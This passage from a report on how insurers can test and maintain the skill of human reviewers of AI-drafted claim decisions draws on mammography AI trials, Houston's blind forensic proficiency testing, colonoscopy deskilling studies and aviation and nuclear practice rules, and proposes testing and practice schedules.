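The 12% difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, just under the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. The trial therefore shows that the AI-supported method was not much worse on this measure, and it saved a lot of reading. The higher share of cancers caught is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have appeared within two years.

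An even larger trial, EDITH, has begun in England. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and run at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

An insurer could copy the MASAI design by having an AI checker score each draft and sending only the riskiest to two reviewers. But the AI in MASAI examined images it had not produced, whereas the insurer's checker would examine another AI's reasoning. If both systems use the same model, they may misread the same exclusion, and the checker would then give low risk scores to the drafts that most need a second reviewer.

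Average accuracy does not show whether two reviewers miss the same errors. RSNA reports that AI caught 91% of cancers in the PERFORMS test cases and human readers caught 90%, but they may have missed the same cancers or different ones. Before relying on an AI checker, the insurer should run it on the error library and count the errors that both the checker and the human reviewers miss.

### Who should judge first

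Hiding one reviewer's decision from the other takes almost no effort. Cooper and colleagues used records for 1.1 million women to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 33.0% of the time if they could see that decision and 38.6% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, seeing the decision made practically no difference. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some unnecessary recalls, and many of those cases never went to arbitration because the two readers agreed.

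Independent reading was associated with slightly fewer recalls (3.96% against 4.16%) and no clear difference in cancers found. Some of this may reflect differences between centres, since first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women where second readers worked independently. Six centres that used both methods showed a similar pattern. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers choose to reveal the first opinion. The insurer's software should hide the first reviewer's opinion until the second reviewer has saved a decision.

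The claims reviewer does not have time to decide every case before seeing the AI's draft, and may not always need to. The MASAI radiologists had the AI's marks and still did at least as well as standard double reading, so seeing an AI's opinion early is not always harmful.

Requiring independent evidence is a cheaper safeguard. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment at the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam. Staff who review recordings for cheating saw false AI alerts attached to honest candidates' sessions, and upheld half of them. The company then told reviewers that the decision was theirs and that they had to find evidence in the video before upholding an alert. After that, they rejected 71% of the false alerts, up from 50%, but also 13% of genuine ones, up from 9%.

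If upholding an alert counts as flagging a cheat, d′ rose from 1.34 to 1.68, so reviewers apparently became better at telling genuine alerts from false ones, as well as more reluctant to uphold alerts. The company ran the two versions one after the other, without assigning reviewers at random, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. A claims reviewer could follow the same rule by citing the sentence in the surveyor's report that supports a refusal before accepting the refusal.

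For high-risk claims, the insurer could also have one reviewer check the draft while the other decides the claim from the file alone. If both read the draft first, the same plausible but wrong reason may mislead both, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the draft is right. Deciding the eight weekly water-damage refusals this way would take 80 minutes, at ten minutes each. Nobody has tested this arrangement on claims, so the insurer should try it on library cases first and compare how many errors the pair catches when both see the draft and when only one does.

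## Announced and blind proficiency tests

A second reviewer may catch a colleague's miss, but neither will notice if their screens show last year's policy wording or if a letter they rejected goes out anyway. To find such faults, an employer has to send a case with a known answer through the whole process. Forensic laboratories use two kinds of proficiency test. Analysts know when they are taking an announced test, but a blind test looks like ordinary work and they find out only after finishing it. Planted errors are also disguised, but reviewers learn about each one immediately, partly to keep them alert.

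### Tests that analysts know about

Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, usually announced ones that they buy from a vendor. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines the firearms tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major supplier. An examiner receives sample bullets from a known gun, along with four other bullets, and compares the marks under a microscope. For each of the four, the examiner answers "yes" (it came from the known gun), "no" or "inconclusive".

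Examiners usually get 1% or less of these answers wrong, partly because the tests tend to be easy. The president of CTS has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Examiners cite their results in court, although CTS says that its tests do not establish an error rate for the profession.

Laboratories may also take more care over a test than over ordinary work. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some analyse a test sample several times and report the average, but analyse an ordinary sample only once. Anecdotally, some also halt other work to concentrate on a test. In a national study from 1977, forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones. A claims reviewer who knows a draft is a test could likewise spend 15 minutes on it and open every document.

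The vendor's choice of correct answers can affect test results as much as the examiners' skill. In a 2023 CTS test, none of the four bullets came from the known gun. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners got it right, so it revealed little about their relative skill. The other three were harder.

| Answer on the three harder bullets | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
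| Yes (wrong) | 161 | 19% |
| No (right) | 272 | 32% |
| Inconclusive | 407 | 48% |

CTS accepted both "no" and "inconclusive" as correct, because laboratories that tried the test beforehand had given both answers. Under that rule, the error rate is 19%. It rises to 37% if inconclusive answers are left out and to 68% if they are counted as wrong.

The examiners' professional association asked some of those who had answered "yes" what had gone wrong. Some had assumed at least one bullet must match. One had guessed because they believed their laboratory no longer allowed "inconclusive". The test materials also varied. One laboratory bought two copies and found the marks clear enough for a definite answer in only one. An error on a proficiency test can therefore come from the examiner, the laboratory's instructions or the test itself.

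### How Houston disguises its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, began blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the testing works.

1. Quality staff, who report to senior management and not to the laboratory sections, study how real evidence arrives and prepare something similar. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and pack the tubes in the usual police kit.
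2. They invent a suspect, an address and an offence, and obtain a genuine case number from the police records system.
3. They take the evidence to the police property room, where it gets the same barcode as any other item.
4. They request an analysis in the name of a police officer who has agreed to this. They also tell the officer about the test, in case an analyst calls with a question.
5. Analysts examine the evidence, check one another's work and write a report as usual.
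6. Quality staff compare the report with the expected result, and record who did the work and which instruments they used. Analysts can later cite their results in court.

The firearms section does not fully separate testers from the people they test, because its own managers make the mock evidence and judge whether the results are satisfactory.

Between September 2015 and December 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 blind test cases to its analysts, who completed 901. The laboratory judged their work on all 901 satisfactory. Analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests.

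| Type of work | Completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and drugs in blood or urine | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprints | 141 | 4 (3%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| Second opinions on firearms | 40 | Not applicable |

The 40 second opinions were not really blind tests. Examiners could not see a colleague's conclusion, but they knew they were taking part, and some of the evidence may have come from real cases. Analysts recognised about 6% of the other 861 as tests.

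A "satisfactory" case could still contain a mistake. In one, an analyst copied only part of the text messages on a phone because of their format, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The drug analysis then made the fingerprint work impossible, and the laboratory added a third check. Quality staff made mistakes too. While preparing a sample that should have contained only cocaine, they contaminated it with methamphetamine, which an analyst then found.

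Blind tests can also reveal small errors that always go in the same direction. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 of the blood tests. Results did not differ significantly between the eight analysts or the three instruments. But the samples with a target of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for most drivers in Texas, all measured between 0.073 and 0.078. Each passed because it was within the accepted margin of about 9%. An insurer should look for such patterns too, because payments that are always slightly too low could all pass individually.

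### The firearms results and the meaning of "inconclusive"

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases that Houston's examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Eleven examiners made 570 determinations. Nobody could establish the right answer afterwards for 12 of these, and another 29 concerned fragments or pellets that examiners could not usefully compare. The remaining 529 had a definite answer.

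| True answer | Examiner says "same gun" | Examiner says "inconclusive" | Examiner says "different guns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386) | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns (143) | 0 | 106 | 37 |

No examiner matched a bullet or cartridge case to the wrong gun or ruled out the right one, so the laboratory recorded no unsatisfactory results. But examiners called 225 comparisons inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues report a rate of 40.3%, counting the 29 fragments and pellets in the total. Without them, the rate is 42.5%.

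Many of the 225 inconclusive answers may have been reasonable. The laboratory deliberately included difficult evidence, such as bullets from guns that leave poor marks, so the rate of such answers could be lower in real cases. However, it did not consistently record in advance which comparisons it expected to be inconclusive, so nobody can work out how many of the answers were justified.

Some examiners may also have answered differently because they recognised the test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of the Houston data by Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's head, Peter Stout. The analysis found that examiners who realised they were taking a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal that published it is investigating their concerns. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised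 tests, and those cases may have been unusual in other ways. If the finding is right, a claims reviewer who suspects a test might escalate a draft that they would normally decide themselves.

Researchers disagree about how to score "inconclusive" answers. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) notes that studies of examiners' accuracy almost always count them as correct. Supporters point out that some evidence is too damaged to support a definite answer, and that forcing one would cause errors. But Maria Cuellar, a statistician, told Undark that she would not give a student credit for answering "inconclusive" in an exam.

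Another option is to leave inconclusive answers out of the calculation. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, did this for a study of handwriting examiners, and the rate of false matches rose from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusive decisions as neither errors nor correct answers, and had already published the rate he preferred, along with several others.

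Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that no single error rate is enough. A laboratory that always answered "inconclusive" would never make an error, but its work would be useless. They recommend publishing the full table of answers, as above, and judging separately whether each inconclusive answer followed the laboratory's procedure.

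The full table also shows that an "inconclusive" answer was weak evidence that the guns were different. Houston's examiners gave it for 74% of comparisons between different guns and 31% of those involving the same gun, so it was about 2.4 times as likely when the guns were different. A court that ignored an inconclusive result could be ignoring evidence in the defendant's favour.

### Scoring reviewers who escalate every hard case

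*How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner who can answer "inconclusive" has two thresholds instead of one, and the same is true of a reviewer who can escalate. The reviewer accepts a draft if the evidence of an error is below the lower threshold, rejects it if the evidence is above the upper one, and escalates anything in between. A reviewer can therefore avoid almost every mistake by moving the thresholds further apart and leaving the difficult decisions to someone else.

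Here are two imaginary claims reviewers.

| Reviewer | Draft | Accepts | Rejects or corrects | Escalates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides most cases | Wrong | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Decides most cases | Sound | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Escalates hard cases | Wrong | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Escalates hard cases | Sound | 68% | 2% | 30% |

If escalating counts as correct, the second reviewer handles 95% of wrong drafts correctly, compared with 75% for the first. If the insurer excludes escalations from the score, the second still leads, 83% to 72%. But the second reviewer escalates about 152 of 500 drafts a week, compared with 20 for the first. If each escalation takes a specialist an hour, one such reviewer would keep nearly four specialists busy.

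Counting every escalation as wrong would be unfair to the reviewer, because some cases need a specialist, and the specialist may correct the draft. The insurer should decide before the test whether the reviewer should escalate, then score the result as follows.

| Mock case | Accepts | Rejects or corrects | Escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound draft that the reviewer can decide | Correct | False alarm | Unnecessary escalation |
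| Wrong draft that the reviewer can decide | Miss | Catch | Unnecessary escalation, though a specialist may still correct the error |
| Case that the rules reserve for a specialist | Missed escalation | Missed escalation | Correct |

The table of test results should show the number of cases in every cell and exclude escalations from the catch rate. A reviewer who often escalates cases unnecessarily may need practice in making decisions, but the escalation rules may also be vague.

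### A blind test of the claims process

No study has tested this procedure on people who review AI outputs. It adapts Houston's method to the insurer.

1. A quality team outside the claims department writes a complete mock claim. Two experts independently decide what the insurer should do and whether the reviewer should escalate. A claims handler who will not be tested then tries to pick out the mock file from several real ones.
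2. The team submits the claim through the usual website or call centre, under a policy created for the test, and the AI system drafts a decision. If the draft is sound, the case tests for false alarms. When the team needs a wrong draft, it can replace the AI's draft with one containing a known error before a reviewer sees it.
3. The computer assigns the claim like any other. Only the quality team and a system administrator know that it is a test. The claimant's and surveyor's contact details lead to the quality team, which answers any questions in character.
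4. A hidden code blocks letters and payments, as it does for planted errors, and keeps the claim out of fraud databases, business statistics and training data for the AI. Houston takes similar care to keep its mock fingerprints out of the state and national databases.
5. The team follows the claim until the final letter would go out, including any specialist's decision. It saves what each person saw on their screen.
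6. The team then tells everyone who handled the claim and asks whether they suspected a test. It reports the suspected cases separately.

Like Houston's analysts, staff should know that the insurer runs blind tests, but not when. The insurer should include mock claims in its workload planning and suspend them during a backlog, so that tests do not delay real claims.

### Finding the cause of a failure

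When a wrong decision gets through, the quality team should first check its mock file, which may contain a mistake or have more than one reasonable answer. The team can then use the saved record to find out where the process failed.

| What the record shows | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer rejected the draft, but the system prepared the original letter for sending | Routing | Fix the system and look for real letters that it sent by mistake |
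| The surveyor's report did not appear on the screen | Tools | Fix the display and re-check real claims from the same period |
| The reviewer followed guidance that still described last year's policy | Instructions | Correct the guidance and re-check claims that depended on it |
| The evidence and guidance were clear, but the reviewer missed the error | Individual error, or a weakness that colleagues share | Give similar cases to other reviewers before deciding |

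Suppose a reviewer misses an error, and ten others then get a claim with the same error but different names and details. If eight of them also miss it, retraining only the first reviewer would leave most of the problem in place. If all ten catch it, the first reviewer probably needs practice on that type of error.

As with planted errors, one miss is weak evidence about a reviewer's ability, but the insurer should re-check some of that reviewer's recent decisions on similar claims.

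### Cost, trust and recognisable cases

Staff time is the main cost. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time employees. The target in 2018 was 71 cases a month, or about four and a half hours of staff time per case. Supplies were cheap apart from blood samples, which cost $28,901 that year. Supplies for the blind firearms tests cost nothing, while the laboratory spent $2,245 on announced firearms tests from an outside provider.

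An insurer with 20 reviewers could start with five mock claims a week. At Houston's rate, preparing and tracking them would take about 23 hours, though claim files may need less work than physical evidence. If half the drafts contained an error, the insurer would have about 125 known errors a year, enough to estimate the whole team's catch rate to within about 8 percentage points.

Each reviewer would see only about six of those errors, too few to judge individual performance. Houston has the same problem. Over five and a half years, each firearms examiner was the main examiner on between one and 11 blind cases. An examiner who got one case in five wrong would still have about a 9% chance of completing 11 without an error. Blind tests are therefore better for checking the whole process, while the entry examination and planted errors provide more evidence about individuals.

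Staff may resent being deceived. Houston made a game of spotting the tests, in which an analyst who correctly reports one gets a Starbucks gift card and an analyst who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. Hundl and colleagues, who work on the programme, stress the importance of support from analysts and managers, but they do not report surveying analysts about the programme.

The rewards also help the laboratory make its tests more realistic, because analysts have to explain what gave a case away. Some noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's, so quality staff started writing with their other hand. Others spotted a batch of blood samples with consecutive case numbers. One examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

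The game had the drawback of making analysts more alert to possible tests. Claims reviewers might similarly spend time looking for fake claimants instead of wrong decisions. The insurer could offer reviewers a small reward for explaining what gave a test away, but only after they have finished the case, and recognising the test would not count towards their score.

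## Keeping skill when AI handles most cases

A reviewer who passes every test this year may still get worse at finding errors if AI takes over most of the work. If the insurer lets its AI system settle 90% of claims without a human check, each reviewer sees 50 drafts a week instead of 500. Assuming errors are as common in those 50 as in the rest, the reviewer sees about 26 errors a year instead of 260, and the other 234 go out unread. Only about two of the 26 would be currency errors.

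Automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps people able to handle abnormal situations, as Gan and Gan explain in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). The people who have to step in when the machine fails have therefore had little recent practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first stated this problem clearly in a 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation".

### Three ways to lose a skill

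Someone who joins the insurer after this change may never learn to decide a claim alone. Someone who did learn may get worse through lack of practice, which is how *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling. Another reviewer may be as able as ever but stop looking closely because the AI is usually right.

An unaided test, in which reviewers decide claims from the file with no AI draft, helps to tell these losses apart.

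| Loss | First unaided test | Later unaided test | Planted errors at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill never acquired | Low score | Low score | Catches few |
| Skill faded through disuse | Good score | Lower score | Catches fewer than before |
| Skill kept but not applied | Good score | Still good | Catches fewer than before |

Reviewers need teaching if they never learned the skill and practice if it has faded. If their skill is intact, more training may do little, and the insurer should change the procedure, for example by having reviewers cite evidence before they accept a draft. Reviewers may also catch fewer planted errors because they flag less readily when errors are rarer. The insurer should therefore check both d′ (how well a reviewer distinguishes errors from correct output) and c (how readily the reviewer flags) before concluding that anyone has lost skill.

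The insurer has to run the first unaided test before it automates most claims. Otherwise, when a reviewer scores poorly on a later test, it cannot tell whether the reviewer has got worse or was never good.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

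Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspicious spots on the screen on some days and was off on others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, performed 1,443 examinations without AI.

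| Unaided examinations | Before AI (795) | After AI (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

Only the fall in the detection rate was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. When doctors did use the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate before they had the AI.

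The patients differed between the two periods. The median age was 62 in the earlier group and 59 in the later one, and doctors found adenomas far more often in people aged 60 or over than in younger people (35.6% against 14.8%). The later group also included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. She also points out that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find.

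Poland also suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits.

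Another objection, raised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half, which weakens this objection.

The study also lacked a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as doing worse without AI than the same people would have done if they had never had it. A before-and-after comparison can't measure that, because patients, workloads and experience also change over time.

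In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they saw the whole bowel lining. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions and call for trials.

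### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
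|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved significantly while they had the AI, but neither group was significantly better or worse after using it than before. However, the results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

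Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would suggest a change of habit rather than a lost skill. The Polish study cannot settle this because it measured how doctors performed in ordinary work, not how well they could search when they tried.

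A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues matched 4,712 patients from rooms with and without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had high detection rates at the start improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. Three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some deskilling here too. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the results but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

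In the same data, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI but in only 0.7% in the rooms with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the difference was based on only 47 cancers and that the patients may have differed in unmeasured ways. Even so, the possibility gives an insurer another reason to score severe errors separately.

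### Experiments on working without AI

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads, but they have been very short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online worked on a series of problems for about 15 minutes. Half could ask an AI assistant for help until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone then did the last three problems alone.

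| Task | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand with an unaided test, and the difference shrank to six points.

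How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found in a logic-puzzle experiment that later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

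In these experiments, the comparison group practised alone while the others used AI, so the AI users may have missed a chance to learn rather than lost a skill they already had. The same is true of Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 novice programmers, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes. Those who had AI help understood the material less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. New claims reviewers should therefore decide claims alone before they start working from AI drafts.

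Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session. Nobody yet knows how a year of reviewing AI drafts affects a person's judgement.

### What other professions know about fading skills

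Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose skills they do not use, and lose mental and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. Checking a claim is almost entirely mental work, so skill at it probably fades faster too.

Research on pilots has found similar results. In a 2014 flight simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to handle the controls better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots and found that recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise manual approach. If reviewing is similar, an insurer cannot assume that someone with 20 years in claims will keep their skills without practice.

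Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set minimum amounts of recent practice, which Gan and Gan summarise. The figures are for the United States.

| | Airline pilots | Nuclear reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
| After too little practice | The pilot may not serve until they meet the minimum again | 40 hours of supervised work before resuming |
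| Rare events | Not part of this rule | Yearly practice of specified abnormal events, in a simulator if necessary |
| Testing | Not part of this rule | A yearly operating test |

The landing rule doesn't test how well a pilot would fly by hand for longer. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. In 2016 government inspectors found that the agency was not in a good position to know how often pilots did so. The nuclear rules are a better model for an insurer because they combine regular work, practice on rare events and a test.

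### A maintenance schedule for reviewers

The claims reviewer gets too little practice from 26 real errors a year, so the following schedule adds known errors and unaided work. The insurer should adjust these amounts as results come in, because nobody has tested them on output reviewers.

| Activity | How often | Known errors a year | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide two live claims from the file before opening the draft | Weekly | None | 8.7 |
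| Review planted errors, with a 1 in 25 chance after each live draft | About two a week | 104 | 8.7 |
| Practise on four wrong and four sound library drafts, with feedback | Monthly | 48 | 12 |
| Take an unaided test of 20 new claims | Every six months | None | 6.7 |

The reviewer would then see about 178 errors a year and learn the right answer for at least 152 of them. Each unaided claim adds only five minutes, because the reviewer would have spent five minutes on the draft anyway. When the reviewer's decision differs from the AI's, a claims handler should settle the case and tell the reviewer the result.

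Twelve one-hour sessions of library practice spread over the year should maintain skill better than two days every January, because skill has less time to fade between sessions. Each session should include the types of error the reviewer has gone longest without seeing.

A test of 20 claims is too short to detect a small decline in one reviewer's skill, but it can reveal a decline across the team. If 20 reviewers each take it and get 90% of claims right overall, the margin of error is about three percentage points. To find out whether the AI caused a decline, the insurer could introduce automatic settlement for ten randomly chosen reviewers first and for the other ten six months later. It should compare the two groups' unaided scores just before the second group starts.

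People who have been away need a check before they review alone again.

| Time away from reviewing | What the reviewer does on return |
|---|---|
| Less than a month | Attends the next monthly practice session |
| One to three months | Completes a practice session and learns what has changed in the policy and the AI system |
| Three months to a year | Does the same, takes an unaided test, and has a colleague re-check the first 100 drafts |
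| More than a year | Takes an equivalent form of the entry examination |

The insurer should also treat reviewers as having been away if they review fewer than 200 drafts in a quarter, about a third of the normal number. Otherwise a manager who reviews a few claims a month would keep their certificate without keeping the skill.

Reviewers need extra practice when the AI model changes, even if nobody has been away. Before the switch, each reviewer should have a session on the new version's known errors, including examples of old patterns that no longer apply. For the first month, when the insurer knows least about the system's mistakes, it could send reviewers 20% of claims instead of 10%. That would give each reviewer 100 drafts a week, or about eight hours' work.

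### Which claims people should see

So far the 50 weekly drafts have been a random tenth of the total, but an insurer would normally choose them. One obvious way is to let the AI settle the claims it is confident about and send the rest to people.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this method on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI's estimate was 50%. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often by following it. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

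The researchers then compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |

The last two results are useful for maintaining skill. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made almost no difference to accuracy. An insurer might therefore have reviewers decide the uncertain claims unaided. This would give them practice with little loss of accuracy, though each claim would take longer.

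The fact-checking study differs from claims review in important ways. Its participants were members of the public, about a third of the statements were false, and its accuracy figures treat accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one as equally bad. The researchers also used statements with known answers to adjust the AI's estimates, so that it was right about 90% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. An insurer would have to make the same adjustment with claims before relying on its system's confidence. The study did not measure how any of these arrangements would affect people's skill later.

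Sending people only uncertain claims would also leave them without practice on confident mistakes. If the AI is sure that a burst pipe is gradual wear, no reviewer would see the refusal. The insurer could divide the 50 weekly drafts like this:

- all eight refusals that blame water damage on gradual wear
- the 32 other drafts about which the AI is least confident
- ten drafts chosen at random from the rest.

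In the earlier figures, the eight refusals contain 1.6 errors a week. Even if the AI's confidence doesn't help locate the other errors, the reviewer would see about 98 real errors a year instead of 26. But 83 of them would be the same mistake about water damage, so the reviewer would still need planted errors and library practice for everything else.

The ten random drafts show the kinds of error the AI handles without human review. Reviewers should not know why they received a draft or how confident the AI was, since they might rush through the high-confidence ones.

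### What practice costs and what it protects

The maintenance schedule takes each reviewer 36 hours a year, not counting the time experts spend preparing cases. Automatic settlement saves each reviewer about 36 hours a week, so keeping the skill takes about one fiftieth of the time saved.

An organisation may still be tempted to skip the practice, and more so as its AI improves. Gan and Gan show why with a mathematical model in which an automated checker and human experts look for the same errors. With a weak checker, the organisation keeps its experts in practice, and together they catch 86.8% of errors. The rate falls to 75.0% when the checker first breaks down. With the best checker, they catch 99.3%, so the organisation saves money by dropping routine practice, but the rate falls to 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the incentive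 is realistic.

Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first cases. Suppose an insurer's capable reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. By the fourth month, after three monthly losses, they would have 0.9³, or 73%, of their original skill. The insurer would need about 14 capable reviewers at the start to have the equivalent of ten at that point. Until the training works, it can ask reviewers to flag outputs more readily. In Gan and Gan's model, after the best checker fails, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises the catch rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

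People may soon have little to add, which is the case against all this practice. Agarwal and colleagues tested people with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate at fact-checking than the AI alone. If the same became true of claims, checking individual drafts would no longer be worth the reviewers' time. The insurer would still need some people who can decide claims without AI, to set the reference answers used to check whether the system works.

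How many reviewers an insurer should keep in practice depends on what happens when the AI fails. An insurer with 20 reviewers and 10,000 claims a week could move 18 of them to other work and keep two reviewing full-time, and those two would still see about 260 errors each a year. But if the AI stopped working, they could decide only 480 claims a week at ten minutes each, while 20 practised reviewers could decide 4,800. An insurer that can let most claims wait a few days could manage with the smaller group. One that has to pay for emergency repairs the same day should keep more people in practice.

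## What existing AI-audit credentials certify

Examining reviewers and keeping them in practice takes time, so an insurer might prefer to hire people who already hold a credential. Several organisations offer credentials in auditing or governing AI. These suit system auditors, who examine how an organisation builds and runs AI, but an employer can learn little from them about whether someone would catch a wrongful refusal.

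### Certificates, certification and accreditation

| Credential | Who receives it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Course certificate | Someone who has finished a course | The person attended, and may have passed the course's own test |
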